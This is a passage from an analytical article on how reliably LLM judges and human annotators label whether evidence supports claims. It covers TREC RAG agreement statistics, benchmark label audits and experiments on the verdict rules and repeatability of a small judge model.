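Given these totals, chance alone would produce a match in about 34% of cases (0.408 × 0.461 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.347 × 0.180). Cohen's kappa is therefore

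$$\kappa = \frac{0.560 - 0.339}{1 - 0.339} \approx 0.33.$$

GPT-4o labeled 18% of the pairs "no support", about half as often as the assessors did. Where the labels differed, GPT-4o's indicated more support in 70% of cases.

Many of these differences would not matter to a premise check that marks a premise "verified" only on full support, because "partial" and "none" would both fail. When the three levels are reduced to "full" and "less than full", agreement rises to 74% and kappa to 0.47. But of the sentences that GPT-4o labelled "full support", 34% got a lower label from the assessor who read the same passage. A check that relied on GPT-4o's labels would have marked those sentences "verified".

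### Seeing the model's label first

Agreement was much higher, at 72%, on the topics where the assessors could see GPT-4o's label, and the same calculation gives a kappa of 0.57. The label may have helped tired assessors by prompting them to go back to a sentence they had missed. Or it may have anchored them, meaning that they shifted their own answers towards the label.

The published figures allow a rough test, because they show which disagreements became rarer:

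| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| One level apart | 36.6% | 20.4% |
| "Full" against "none" | 7.4% | 7.5% |

All of the gain in agreement came from labels one level apart, where the choice is often close. Disagreements between "full" and "none" were as common as before. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes chose "no support" because they overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. If GPT-4o's label had mainly helped people find such statements, fewer assessors should have chosen "none" where GPT-4o chose "full", but the share of these cases went from 5.9% to 6.3%. The pattern looks more like anchoring, with people accepting the model's label on close calls and overruling it when they saw a plain mismatch.

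This is suggestive at best, because the assessors edited labels on different topics from those they judged from scratch. GPT-4o's labels had a similar distribution on both sets of topics, so a large difference in difficulty is less likely, though still possible. A proper test would give randomly chosen assessors the same pairs with a correct label, a wrong label or no label, and count how often they adopted the wrong one.

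Whatever its cause, the difference between edited and independent labels matters to anyone who builds reference labels by having people correct a model's output. GPT-4o would have scored 16 points higher against the edited labels than against the independent ones. The difference also matters to a reader who checks a premise after seeing that a program has marked it "verified".

### A second opinion on 537 disagreements

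When an assessor and GPT-4o disagree, either could be wrong. Thakur and colleagues drew about 15 disagreements at random from each topic, 537 in all, and gave them to a person who had not taken part in the first round. They also gave them to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, with the prompt that GPT-4o had received. These are the kappas between each new reader and the two original ones:

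| New reader | Assessor's original condition | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | From scratch | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Independent person | Editing GPT-4o's label | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | From scratch | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Editing GPT-4o's label | 0.46 | −0.06 |

The independent person agreed with GPT-4o's label more often than with the assessor's. On topics the assessor labelled from scratch, this person chose GPT-4o's label in 51% of cases, the assessor's in 31% and the remaining label in 18%. Where the assessor had seen GPT-4o's label and overruled it, the independent person chose GPT-4o's label in 52% of cases and the assessor's in 37%.

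Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. The result is evidence against treating one assessor's label as the truth, but it is weaker evidence that a model can replace the assessor, partly because the sample contains only disagreements. GPT-4o and the assessor had already agreed on 56% of all from-scratch judgments, and on those pairs the independent person would match both or neither. GPT-4o's 20-point lead in agreement with the independent person applies only to the other 44%, so it comes to about 9 points over all from-scratch judgments. For the edited labels, it comes to about 4 points.

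The lead also depends on one person's standard. On the 537 pairs, this person chose "full support" half the time, the two models chose "partial support" about half the time, and the assessors chose "no support" 47% of the time. GPT-4o's usual answer fell between this person's and the assessors', and that alone would bring it closer to this person than the assessors were. A stricter independent reader might have agreed more with the assessors.

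An example from Thakur and colleagues shows that the label can depend on how strictly support is judged. One answer included the claim that some of Swift's partners had reportedly taken advantage of her naivety. The fragment they highlight as support describes only one partner. They count "full support" as correct and GPT-4o's "partial support" as a mistake, but a reader who takes the plural "partners" literally could defend GPT-4o's label.

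In other cases, the error is plain. An assessor chose "no support" for a sentence saying that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. GPT-4o also mistakenly treated police and security specialists as the same thing, overlooked unsupported details at the end of a sentence, and chose "partial support" for passages that shared only a theme with the sentence.

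Llama's kappa with GPT-4o is 0.60, twice the independent person's. Two models given the same prompt tend to give the same answer even on pairs where an assessor disagreed with them, so a second model's agreement adds less confidence than a second person's would.

The study does not report how often two assessors working independently agree on a random sample of pairs, so it leaves open how well GPT-4o can stand in for an assessor. GPT-4o would be as good a stand-in as another assessor if that rate were 56%, but a poor one if it were 80%.

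### Reliable rankings from unreliable verdicts

Thakur and colleagues also point to how similarly GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the 45 systems. They measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was above 0.79 in every comparison, so the two ordered about nine in ten pairs the same way.

A ranking can be that good while many single verdicts are wrong. Each system's score averages roughly 150 from-scratch judgments, so mistakes in opposite directions largely cancel out. If the judge is equally generous to every system, the order doesn't change. With full support counted as 1, partial as 0.5 and none as 0, the from-scratch judgments average 0.53 by the assessors' labels and 0.64 by GPT-4o's. That gap hardly matters to someone choosing the best of 45 systems, but the resident has only one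 verdict on premise 3, with no others to offset any error in it.

The 2025 edition of the track repeated the comparison using GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report support scores from NIST assessors and from the model on 17 topics. They call the model a reliable surrogate for the assessors for comparing systems, but note that agreement is weaker on individual topics. They do not report how often the model and the assessors gave the same label to a sentence.

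The model again gave nearly every system a higher score than the assessors did, with a median gap of about 0.13 on the same scale from 0 to 1. The gap varied a lot between systems. One scored 0.78 with the assessors and 0.82 with the model, while another scored 0.49 with the assessors, which put it 17th, and 0.80 with the model, which put it 6th. Subtracting a fixed amount from the model's scores would therefore not reproduce the assessors' scores.

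Another task in the same track shows that models can rank search systems well despite very low agreement with assessors on single documents. Participants and organisers had models grade each document's relevance to a topic on a five-level scale. Scores from a group of these models ranked search systems much as the assessors' grades did, yet no automatic grader matched the assessors' grades on more than 34% of the documents. Relevance is a looser question than support, and five levels leave more room to differ, so this figure does not apply to support verdicts.

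### GPT-5 mini in place of missing assessors

A second TREC track in 2025, RAGTIME, does report agreement on single verdicts. Systems wrote English reports from news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, and assessors judged whether each cited document fully supported its sentence. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, by Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), reports that an error in assigning the work left 7,961 of the 25,032 sentence-document pairs without a human label. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to label those pairs.

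To see how far they could trust GPT-5 mini, they ran it on a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that assessors had already labelled. The assessors agreed with 81.5% of its "supported" verdicts (precision), and it found 81.4% of the pairs that the assessors had called supported (recall). If "balanced" means 500 supported and 500 unsupported pairs, it wrongly called about 92 pairs supported and missed about 93 supported ones, for a kappa of about 0.63. GPT-4o's kappa in 2024 was 0.47 with the levels reduced to two, but the texts and the mix of labels differ too much for a close comparison.

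When the organisers checked a small sample of the assessors' labels, they agreed with the assessors about as often as GPT-5 mini did. They do not report the agreement rate or the sample size, and they ask for more validation. If the finding holds, a second person might also have disagreed with the assessor on many of GPT-5 mini's 185 apparent errors. A better model could then score only slightly higher on this test, and only a third reader could show which of its remaining errors are real.

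RAGTIME also shows how an automatic judge can change an evaluation's conclusion. Lawrie and colleagues rescored the shorter reports using Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, as the judge. Several systems had adequate citations for more than 90% of their sentences according to Llama, but no system exceeded 64% according to the mostly human labels. The organisers write that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks, which fits Llama's scores much better than the assessors'.

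The assessor-based scores may be somewhat too low. GPT-5 mini supplied the missing labels, about a third of the total, and the resulting ranking of systems is closer to the ranking with every missing label set to "not supported" (a tau of 0.91) than to the ranking with every one set to "supported" (0.48). Lawrie and colleagues infer that GPT-5 mini was very strict on these pairs. That seems inconsistent with the balanced sample, where it labeled about as many pairs supported as the assessors did. The scoring rule may explain part of the difference, because a sentence with several citations counts as supported only if every cited document fully supports it.

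### Why careful readers disagree

Three studies report how far people agree on similar tasks, and two of them trace the causes of disagreement. In *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), trained annotators checked 87,026 claims, written for the dataset, against Wikipedia's text and tables. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), three people checked claims from language models against up to ten Google results, and 50 of the claims went to all three. In *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), five people checked claims from a model's answers about the news against nine or ten articles per question. The table below includes Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which extend the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators.

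| Study | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Aly and colleagues | Wikipedia sentences and table cells that each annotator finds | kappa 0.65 |
| Song and colleagues | Snippets from up to ten search results | Fleiss' kappa 0.73 |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | Nine or ten full news articles | Krippendorff's alpha 0.49 |

All three values are above the 0.33 measured between GPT-4o and the TREC assessors. People may therefore agree with each other more than GPT-4o agreed with them, but the tasks are too different to establish this. The highest value also comes from the smallest sample, in which all three annotators agreed on 41 of 50 claims (82%, with a 95% interval from about 69% to 90%).

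The lowest value, 0.49, is the more informative one because Metropolitansky and Larson got it despite taking unusual care in choosing and instructing their annotators. They tested six freelancers on 42 claims, kept the four whose labels met their standard, and gave them detailed feedback halfway through. One of the two researchers was the fifth annotator. The instructions ran to several pages and told annotators to judge support by whether they would feel comfortable writing "according to the news articles" in front of the claim.

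Some disagreements are simple mistakes. In the VERISCORE study, one annotator accepted a search result about the Venezuelan writer Guillermo Sucre as evidence that a Luis Guillermo Rivera had written literary criticism. Thakur and colleagues suspect that TREC assessors sometimes relied on memory, because the assessors occasionally chose "full support" when the passage contained nothing to support the sentence. A second reader or a label audit can correct such mistakes.

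Unclear claims cause disagreements that more careful reading cannot resolve. Song and colleagues describe a claim about the birthplace of a woman whose name several people share. The search results covered more than one of them, and the three annotators gave three different labels. Premise 3 of the resident's argument has the same weakness once a program separates it from its context. If the city has several neighbours, "the neighbouring town" could mean any of them, and a report on the wrong one could seem to support the premise.

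People also differ in how much inference they accept. One claim in the VERISCORE study was that the disposal of radioactive waste aims to ensure public health. A US regulation in the search results lists "protection of the general population from releases" as an objective. Two annotators accepted this as support, and the third called the evidence inconclusive. On another claim, that parents can choose traits such as eye colour, one annotator did not accept the evidence as support because the sources said only that parents "could" do so in theory. These annotators had read the evidence correctly but disagreed about whether it was enough to support the claims. Readers of the town's road report might likewise disagree about whether "fell after" is enough to support "reduced".

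Written guidelines can settle such cases, but different guidelines can give different answers. Aly and colleagues discuss the claim that Shakira is Canadian, checked against a Wikipedia page that describes her as a Colombian singer and mentions no link to Canada. Under the rules of FEVER, an earlier dataset of the same kind, the label would be "not enough information", because nothing on the page rules out a second nationality. Aly and colleagues found that unnatural, so they told annotators to label a claim "refuted" if it would have misled them. Their annotators still needed an explicit statement to label a claim "supported". A judge trained on FEVER could therefore score lower on FEVEROUS because it applies FEVER's rules.

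Longer claims make all of this harder. FEVEROUS claims average 25 words, compared with 9 in FEVER, and need evidence from one or two sentences and three table cells. All three VERISCORE annotators differed on only one other claim, that winning a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Checking it requires evidence of the win, the reputation and the link between them. Song and colleagues note that the claim is hard to break down further because its parts depend on each other. Premise 3 is hard to break down for the same reason.

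Missing links of this kind are common. Song and colleagues found that the search results contradicted only 9 of 320 claims and were inconclusive for 135, typically because the claim was too general or because nothing confirmed one of its parts or the connection between them. Weak premises probably also lack evidence more often than they are contradicted, and readers' standards differ most when evidence is missing.

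Annotators can also disagree because they have read different evidence. In FEVEROUS, annotators searched Wikipedia themselves, and Aly and colleagues report very high agreement on the verdict when two annotators had selected identical evidence. A premise check avoids this source of disagreement by giving its judge a fixed packet, but two programs with equally good judges can still return opposite verdicts on the same premise if their search results differ.

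People often know which of their own labels are doubtful. Metropolitansky and Larson let annotators mark any label as uncertain, without penalty. On the 56% of claims that nobody marked, alpha was 0.68, and on the rest it was 0.38. They cite a similar pattern in an earlier dataset, AmbiFC, where alpha was 0.55 for claims that annotators felt sure about and 0.21 for the others. They reviewed the disagreements in their own data and found that some were errors, while others reflected reasonable differences in how people had read the claim or the evidence. They suggest that future datasets record the distribution of annotators' answers as well as a single label. Researchers could then separate a judge's errors on claims that nearly everyone reads alike from its errors on claims that divide people.

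None of these studies reports choosing annotators for their knowledge of the subject, and experts might not agree with each other any more often. One road safety engineer might reject the town's two counts as support for premise 3 because towns often lower a speed limit after an unusually bad year, and deaths then tend to fall even if the limit does nothing. Another, who has read many studies in which lower limits saved lives, might accept the same counts as one more example. Both would be using knowledge from outside the passage, which the definition of support excludes.

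## Wrong and ambiguous labels in the benchmarks

A judge can lose points on a benchmark because careful readers disagree about a claim, but also because the label is simply wrong.

Suppose a judge is right on a share $a$ of claims, and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong. With only two labels, the judge matches a correct label when it is right and a wrong label when it is wrong. If its errors have nothing to do with the errors in the labels, its measured accuracy is

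$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

With 6.7% of labels wrong, a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 84.6%, one that is right 95% of the time scores 89.0%, and a perfect judge scores 93.3%. These figures assume that the judges' mistakes are unrelated to the label errors. In that case, label errors lower the scores of good judges and narrow the gaps between them, but don't change their order. The order can change when a judge and the annotators make the same mistakes. If both overlook the same sentence in a long report, the judge's wrong answer is scored as correct, while a judge that takes the sentence into account is marked wrong.

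### 344 disputed labels

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for wrong and ambiguous labels in the eleven datasets of LLM-AggreFact and three others that require scientific reading or several steps of reasoning. They first had a language model remove claims that nobody could check without more context, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." This removed about 42% of the claims. After further filtering and balancing, 1,749 claims remained, about half of them labelled as supported.

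Four LLMs (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) then judged every claim and wrote out their reasoning. At least one model's verdict differed from the label on 40% of the claims. GPT-4o mini checked whether the reasoning behind these verdicts covered every part of the claim, whether the verdict followed from it, and whether each step was sound. The reasoning passed all three checks for 344 claims, and only these went to human readers.

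Five of the researchers read the claims, with two assigned to each. Both readers saw the model's reasoning and judged whether it was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. If neither saw anything debatable, the claim counted as mislabelled when both accepted the reasoning and as a model error when both rejected it. All other claims counted as ambiguous. The two readers agreed on only 52.4% of claims at first, so the team reviewed 171 cases in which one of them might have made a mistake. The final count was 117 mislabelled claims, 159 ambiguous ones and 68 model errors.

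The model was therefore clearly at fault in a fifth of the disputes that people read. The models may have made more than 68 errors, because the three checks had already removed disputes in which the reasoning looked poor.

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous claims into four main kinds:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | What the document contains | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | A profile of a fashion photographer, with only the surname Richardson | Terry Richardson is a famous fashion photographer |
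| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company's statement that its tweet was a joke and meant no offence | The company apologised |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | A table of the Araona language's consonants that includes the phonetic symbol ɲ | Araona has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10.1% | An average weight of 197.9 pounds for American men | The average is around 198 pounds |

A claim counted as ambiguous if even one reader doubted it, though few people would dispute that 197.9 is around 198. The apology is a better example of ambiguity, because whether the company's statement is an apology depends, as with premise 3, on how much a reader is willing to infer.

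Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 labels and removed the 159 ambiguous claims, which they collected in a separate set called GrayFacts. They named the cleaned benchmark ClearFacts and used it to rescore nine judges that had not taken part in the screening. Their measure, macro F1, gives equal weight to the two labels, as balanced accuracy does. These are the five judges that ranked highest before the cleaning:

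| Judge | Score before | Score after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 | 1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5-32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3-70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 | 4 |

MiniCheck-7B's score rose by almost eight points, but it fell from second to fifth because the three judges that overtook it each gained about twelve. Some errors remained after the cleaning. The best result was 88.7, from o1 with nine worked examples in the prompt.

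### What the audit could not find

Nobody read a claim when all four LLMs agreed with its label, so any mistake the models shared with the annotators stayed in ClearFacts. About 350 other claims kept their labels because a model disagreed with the label but its reasoning failed a check. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the unread claims may contain errors, and they warn against applying their overall figure of 16% faulty labels to the original datasets.

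Checking only the labels a judge disagrees with also biases its corrected score upwards. Suppose a judge disagrees with 200 of 1,000 labels. If readers find that 100 of those labels are wrong, its measured accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. But if 40 of the 800 labels it agreed with are wrong too, its true accuracy is 86%. Readers would have to check a random sample of the agreements to estimate how many are wrong.

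The way claims were selected probably also contributed to the changes in rank. GrayFacts contains only claims whose labels a screening model disagreed with, so a judge that usually agrees with the screening models is bound to score badly on it. On GrayFacts, o1 scored 9.4, below the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B (13.5) and far below MiniCheck-7B (30.9). Seo and colleagues suspect that the datasets follow different conventions for ambiguous cases, which may also be true. Either way, removing these claims helps o1 much more than MiniCheck-7B. Part of MiniCheck-7B's fall in rank may only mean that it agrees less with the four screening models.

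Those LLMs also applied a lenient standard, since their prompt let them count a claim as supported if the document either stated or strongly implied it. With that prompt, o1 labeled about 85% of the GrayFacts claims as supported. With a prompt that included the nine worked examples and required rejecting a claim if any of its information was missing, the share was about 60%. Under stricter instructions, the screening models would have flagged different labels as questionable.

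Finally, the readers saw the model's argument before they decided, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT. This could have anchored them, as GPT-4o's labels may have anchored the TREC assessors. In an earlier audit, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem. They drew 640 examples from four factual-consistency datasets, and two of the researchers reread every example where a group of LLMs disagreed with the label, without seeing the label or the LLMs' answer. They found that 6% to 21% of the examples in each dataset were mislabeled, and that the label was wrong in 46% of all the disputed examples. Many labels are therefore wrong even in the judgement of readers who haven't seen a model's argument. But this audit also kept every label that the models agreed with.

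### Asking annotators to review their reasons

A second annotator's label can show that two people disagree, but not whether one of them made a mistake. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had annotators reconsider their own reasons. Four people labelled 500 NLI items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They could choose more than one label per item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, each of them read all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if everyone who chose it rejects their own explanation the second time.

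In one item, the passage gives a price for newspaper preprints that may be "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the claim is that preprints can cost as much as $5. The four annotators used all three NLI labels. In the second round, the annotators who had chosen entailment and contradiction each rejected their own answer, although two colleagues found the explanation for contradiction acceptable. The disagreement therefore came from two mistakes rather than a difference of opinion. The remaining label, neutral, is correct because the passage gives a lowest price but no highest one.

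Most items were harder to settle. The annotators had given the 500 items an average of 1.76 different labels each (878 in total), and they withdrew 129 of these labels (15%). Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50, but an average of 1.5 labels per item remained. Under a stricter rule, which kept an explanation only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted it, alpha rose to 0.69 and the average fell to 1.28.

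The same procedure could sort the disagreements about premise 3. An annotator who chose "supported" after misreading the report as giving a cause would probably withdraw the label on rereading, so that label is an error. Another might have chosen "supported" and written that officials put the two counts next to the new limit to show its effect, while a colleague wrote that less traffic could explain the fall. Both would probably keep their labels, which reflect different readings of the report.

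People don't always recognise their own mistakes, though. Either the writers or their colleagues rejected 153 explanations for the label "neutral", but the writers still approved 92 of them. "Neutral" corresponds to "not enough information" in a premise check. Someone who chose it because they missed an implication may well miss it again when they review their answer.

The study also shows why a model's objection to a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong. GPT-4 rated how well each explanation fitted its label. Of the 100 labels it rated lowest, 46 were errors, about as many as colleagues' votes identified (47). But at least 43 of the other 54 were valid labels for items with more than one valid label. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might be better at telling errors from valid labels.

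### Audits that found missed errors

In Seo and colleagues' audit, the number of claims labelled unsupported fell from about 870 to 693, while the number labelled supported rose slightly. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, found mostly the opposite error, where the original label was supported but should not have been. They relabelled 227 chatbot turns from four dialogue benchmarks, whether or not a model disputed the original label. A model split each turn into claims, and three linguistics students corrected the list and labelled each claim. A single unverifiable claim made the whole turn unverifiable.

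The new labels differed from the old ones on 60 turns (26.4%), and 52 of these changed from verifiable to unverifiable. In 34 of the 52, the original annotators had passed a claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. The other 18 contained opinions or admissions of not knowing, so the stricter treatment of such statements may explain the change. Lewis and colleagues warn that different instructions may account for part of the result. They also chose some conversations for their apparent contradictions or abstentions, so 26.4% is not an estimate for the full benchmarks.

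The two procedures probably explain much of the difference in direction. Checking a turn claim by claim draws attention to unsupported details. Seo and colleagues' readers started from a model's argument, usually that the document supported the claim.

Annotators of medical answers also miss errors. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had people mark factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. The annotators had no fixed passage to check the answers against, so their task was broader than judging support. At least two people read each of 1,741 sections. The annotators disagreed on 402 sections and agreed that there was an error in only six. GPT-5 flagged hundreds more. Medical experts and people with fact-checking qualifications then separately reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed. A typical first-round annotator had found only about a fifth of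 the errors, whichever group's decisions are used as the standard.

GPT-5's apparent performance depended heavily on the choice of reference labels. Only 2% of its alarms counted as correct when measured against the sections on which the first annotators agreed, but 90% of the same alarms did once the reviewers' decisions were added. The 90% figure is probably too high, because the reviewers read GPT-5's comments before making their final decisions. Most sections that neither GPT-5 nor any annotator had flagged were not checked again, so this method also misses errors that both the model and the annotators overlooked.

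Expert review did not settle every case either. Two medical experts each reviewed 114 of the sections and agreed on 81%. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05 because they answered "error" almost nine times in ten, and two people giving that answer equally often at random would have agreed on about 80%. The fact-checkers agreed on 67% of the sections that two of them reviewed. Both groups saw mainly disputed sections, so reviewers would probably agree more often on a random sample. Cecil and Freedman cannot tell how many disagreements were slips and how many were real differences of judgement.

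### One correct label or several

A benchmark can treat disagreement between annotators as noise around one correct label, or it can use the distribution of their labels as the reference. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, tested both views on the VariErr annotations. When they took the consensus label as the truth, the odds that an annotator was wrong were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. The odds were instead about a third lower on ambiguous items when each annotator's own later judgement was the truth, which means annotators were more likely to stand by their labels on those items. Most of the variation in this second analysis was between annotators.

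Chew and colleagues conclude that individual readings describe these data better than a single truth does. The evidence is limited because the study had only four annotators and measured ambiguity from the same annotations. They advise using accuracy against one label when disagreement comes mainly from items that everyone finds hard, and comparing judges with the distribution of labels when readers differ in consistent ways.

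The choice of reference determines when a judge is wrong about premise 3. Suppose 60 of 100 careful readers say the town's report supports it and 40 say the report leaves the question open. If only the majority label is correct, a judge that returns "not enough information" is wrong, and so are the 40 readers who agree with it. If the reference is the distribution of readers' answers, neither verdict is an error in itself, but a judge would be wrong to give either one a probability of 99% or to return "refuted", which no reader chose.

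A raw count of votes can make an error look like a minority view, because some votes are mistakes that the annotators would withdraw, as in VariErr. A 60–40 split can also come either from two groups that each reject the other's answer or from 100 people who find both answers reasonable but had to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose asking people to mark every answer they find reasonable. They compared five commercial LLMs as judges of toxic comments. The judge they selected by the usual comparison with single labels performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable answers. Toxicity leaves more room for personal judgement than support does, so the effect on support verdicts may be smaller.

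A premise check still has to mark premise 3 "verified" or leave it unmarked. A written rule can make one label correct again. If the rule requires evidence of the cause for a causal premise, "supported" is wrong for premise 3, even if many readers would accept it without the rule. Without such a rule, it is fair to call a judge wrong only when careful readers would not defend its verdict after hearing the reasons for the alternatives.

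## Controlled experiments on the judging step

A benchmark score counts a judge's errors but doesn't show their causes. The search may have missed the relevant passage, the judge may have misread it, or a later rule may have discarded a correct verdict. Researchers can separate these causes by controlling the judge's input and recording every step up to the final verdict.

### Wrong verdicts on complete evidence

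Pavlíček and colleagues, whose Labor Day case appeared earlier, followed 293 claims from three public test sets in this way. FEVER has claims based on Wikipedia, labelled supported, refuted or "not enough information". FEVER 2.0 adds claims written to make automatic checkers fail. AVeriTeC has real-world claims, with evidence from the web written as questions and answers. It also has a fourth label for conflicting evidence. The judge was a small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters.

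The experiments first made the search almost trivial. The collections held only passages that the annotators had used: 46 for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and between one and ten question-and-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim. Of the 293 claims, 228 had annotated evidence, and for 226 of these a single search put all of it into the packet.

The final verdict was still wrong on 62 of the 228. In two cases the packet lacked part of the evidence, and in four the program failed to produce a usable result. In the other 56, the judge had the complete evidence, so a better search could hardly have prevented the errors.

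In 33 of the 56 errors, the system answered "not enough information" although the annotators had labelled the claim supported or refuted. The judge itself abstained in 15 of these cases, and a rule replaced its verdict in the other 18. In 12 more errors, all on Wikipedia claims, the system's verdict was the opposite of the label.

Many of the judge's own abstentions look like strictness. One claim described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a horror film, and the annotators considered it refuted because the passage described the film as science fiction. The judge abstained, which is defensible because a film can be both. The annotators also marked four AVeriTeC claims as refuted because they came from satirical or fabricated news, while the judge abstained on the grounds that the passages didn't address the event itself. Another abstention is harder to defend because the judge only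 had to calculate a percentage from two stated counts.

Anthropic's Claude proposed these explanations, and no person independently validated them. Still, if a verdict is wrong only when careful readers would not defend it, several of the 56 errors are not clearly errors. Only 7 of the 33 abstentions would affect the result of a premise check, because the other 26 claims were not labelled supported and would have stayed unmarked under a correct verdict too.

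### Rules that overrule the judge

The program checked each reply against four rules. The verdict needed a matching passage and sufficient coverage. It had to be conflicting evidence if, and only if, the judge had rated passages on both sides. If the claim contained a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second call to the model checked whether the passages established who had said what, and when. The program changed any verdict that failed a rule to "not enough information".

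The Labor Day claim shows how such a rule can catch an error without correcting it. The claim says that the holiday cannot honour workers. The judge concluded that the claim was refuted but put "supported" in the verdict field, so the program replaced the verdict. The judge had also rated the retrieved sentence as refuting the claim, and the answer would have been right if the program had taken the verdict from that rating.

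Four other claims followed the same pattern. All five were refuted, and the passage ratings pointed to that label, but the verdict field contained "supported". Two of the claims, including the one about Labor Day, were phrased as negations, which may have contributed to the error.

Across all 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts:

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong before and after |
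|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching passage | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Who said what | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Conflicting evidence | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The coverage rule was never triggered. The rules reduced correct verdicts from 220 to 215, and the whole loss came from AVeriTeC, where accuracy fell from 71% to 65%. A program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66% there, although its balanced accuracy would have been far lower.

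The rule about who said what caused most of the damage. It was applied to a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County because the claim contained the word "declared", and a correct refutation was then thrown out. It was also applied to the claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", because the noun "states" was treated as a verb of speech. These are defects in one program, and its developers could fix them. They went unnoticed in the accuracy score because they looked like a judge abstaining too often.

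In these cases the rules lowered accuracy, but for a premise check they prevented five false "verified" marks and removed two correct ones. Of the ten correct verdicts that the rules removed, eight were "refuted" and two were "supported". The rules also removed the five false "supported" verdicts of the Labor Day kind. Those five are counted as wrong in the table both before and after, because the new verdict, "not enough information", was also wrong.

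### The same request, a different verdict

Pavlíček and colleagues ran the test on the small collections twice. Both times, the judge received the same text for each of the 293 claims, with settings meant to make its answers repeatable, but its verdict changed on 20 of them (7%). Seven verdicts went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed and the judge would have seemed stable from the score alone.

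If each of the five premises independently had a 7% chance of getting a different verdict, the resident would see at least one verdict change in about 30% of repeat runs.

Pavlíček and colleagues don't know the cause. They suspect the server, which reuses stored work from earlier requests and, in these runs, reloaded the model about a hundred times an hour. When a single loaded copy judged 714 other claims twice, each claim got the same reply both times. The 7% rate is therefore specific to one set-up, and anyone who runs a premise check can measure their own rate by repeating the check.

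The order of the passages may matter too. Two search settings returned the same passages for 99 of the 100 AVeriTeC claims, but in a different order for 31 of them. Accuracy was 65% with one setting and 61% with the other, though some of that gap could come from the same instability.

### Ten judges, one set of packets

To test whether these problems were specific to one model, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models from eight families the same packet for each claim. All ten abstained on some of the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted, including abstentions that the rules imposed. The 9-billion-parameter model from the main test abstained least, on 17 claims, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning most, on 82. Size made no obvious difference. Qwen models with 27 and 122 billion parameters abstained on 37 and 28 claims respectively.

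The abstentions were concentrated on some of the 215 claims. At least seven of the ten judges abstained on each of 26 claims, while none abstained on 76. Those 26 claims may be hard, their packets may have been incomplete, or the models may share a strict standard of proof. Nobody checked whether these packets were complete, so the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Contradictions like the one in the Labor Day reply were common. Eight of the ten judges gave at least one verdict that conflicted with all their confident passage ratings. There were 27 such verdicts, and in 19 of them the ratings pointed to the correct label. The rules again lowered accuracy overall, removing 57 correct verdicts and adding 22. One judge lost a net 15 correct verdicts, mainly because it often reported too little coverage for claims it called supported. A rule that is nearly harmless with one judge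 can therefore cause a lot of missed support with another.

### Related passages that settle nothing

A low abstention count can also mean that a judge gives verdicts when it shouldn't. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this by replacing the small collections with full ones: 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for the two FEVER sets and about 73,000 archived web documents for AVeriTeC. The claims, the judge and the size of the packet stayed the same. The table gives the number of correct verdicts:

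| Claims | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported or refuted (66) | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, not enough information (34) | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0, supported or refuted (62) | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, not enough information (31) | 25 | 8 |
| AVeriTeC, supported or refuted (87) | 59 | 34 |
| AVeriTeC, not enough information or conflicting (13) | 6 | 2 |

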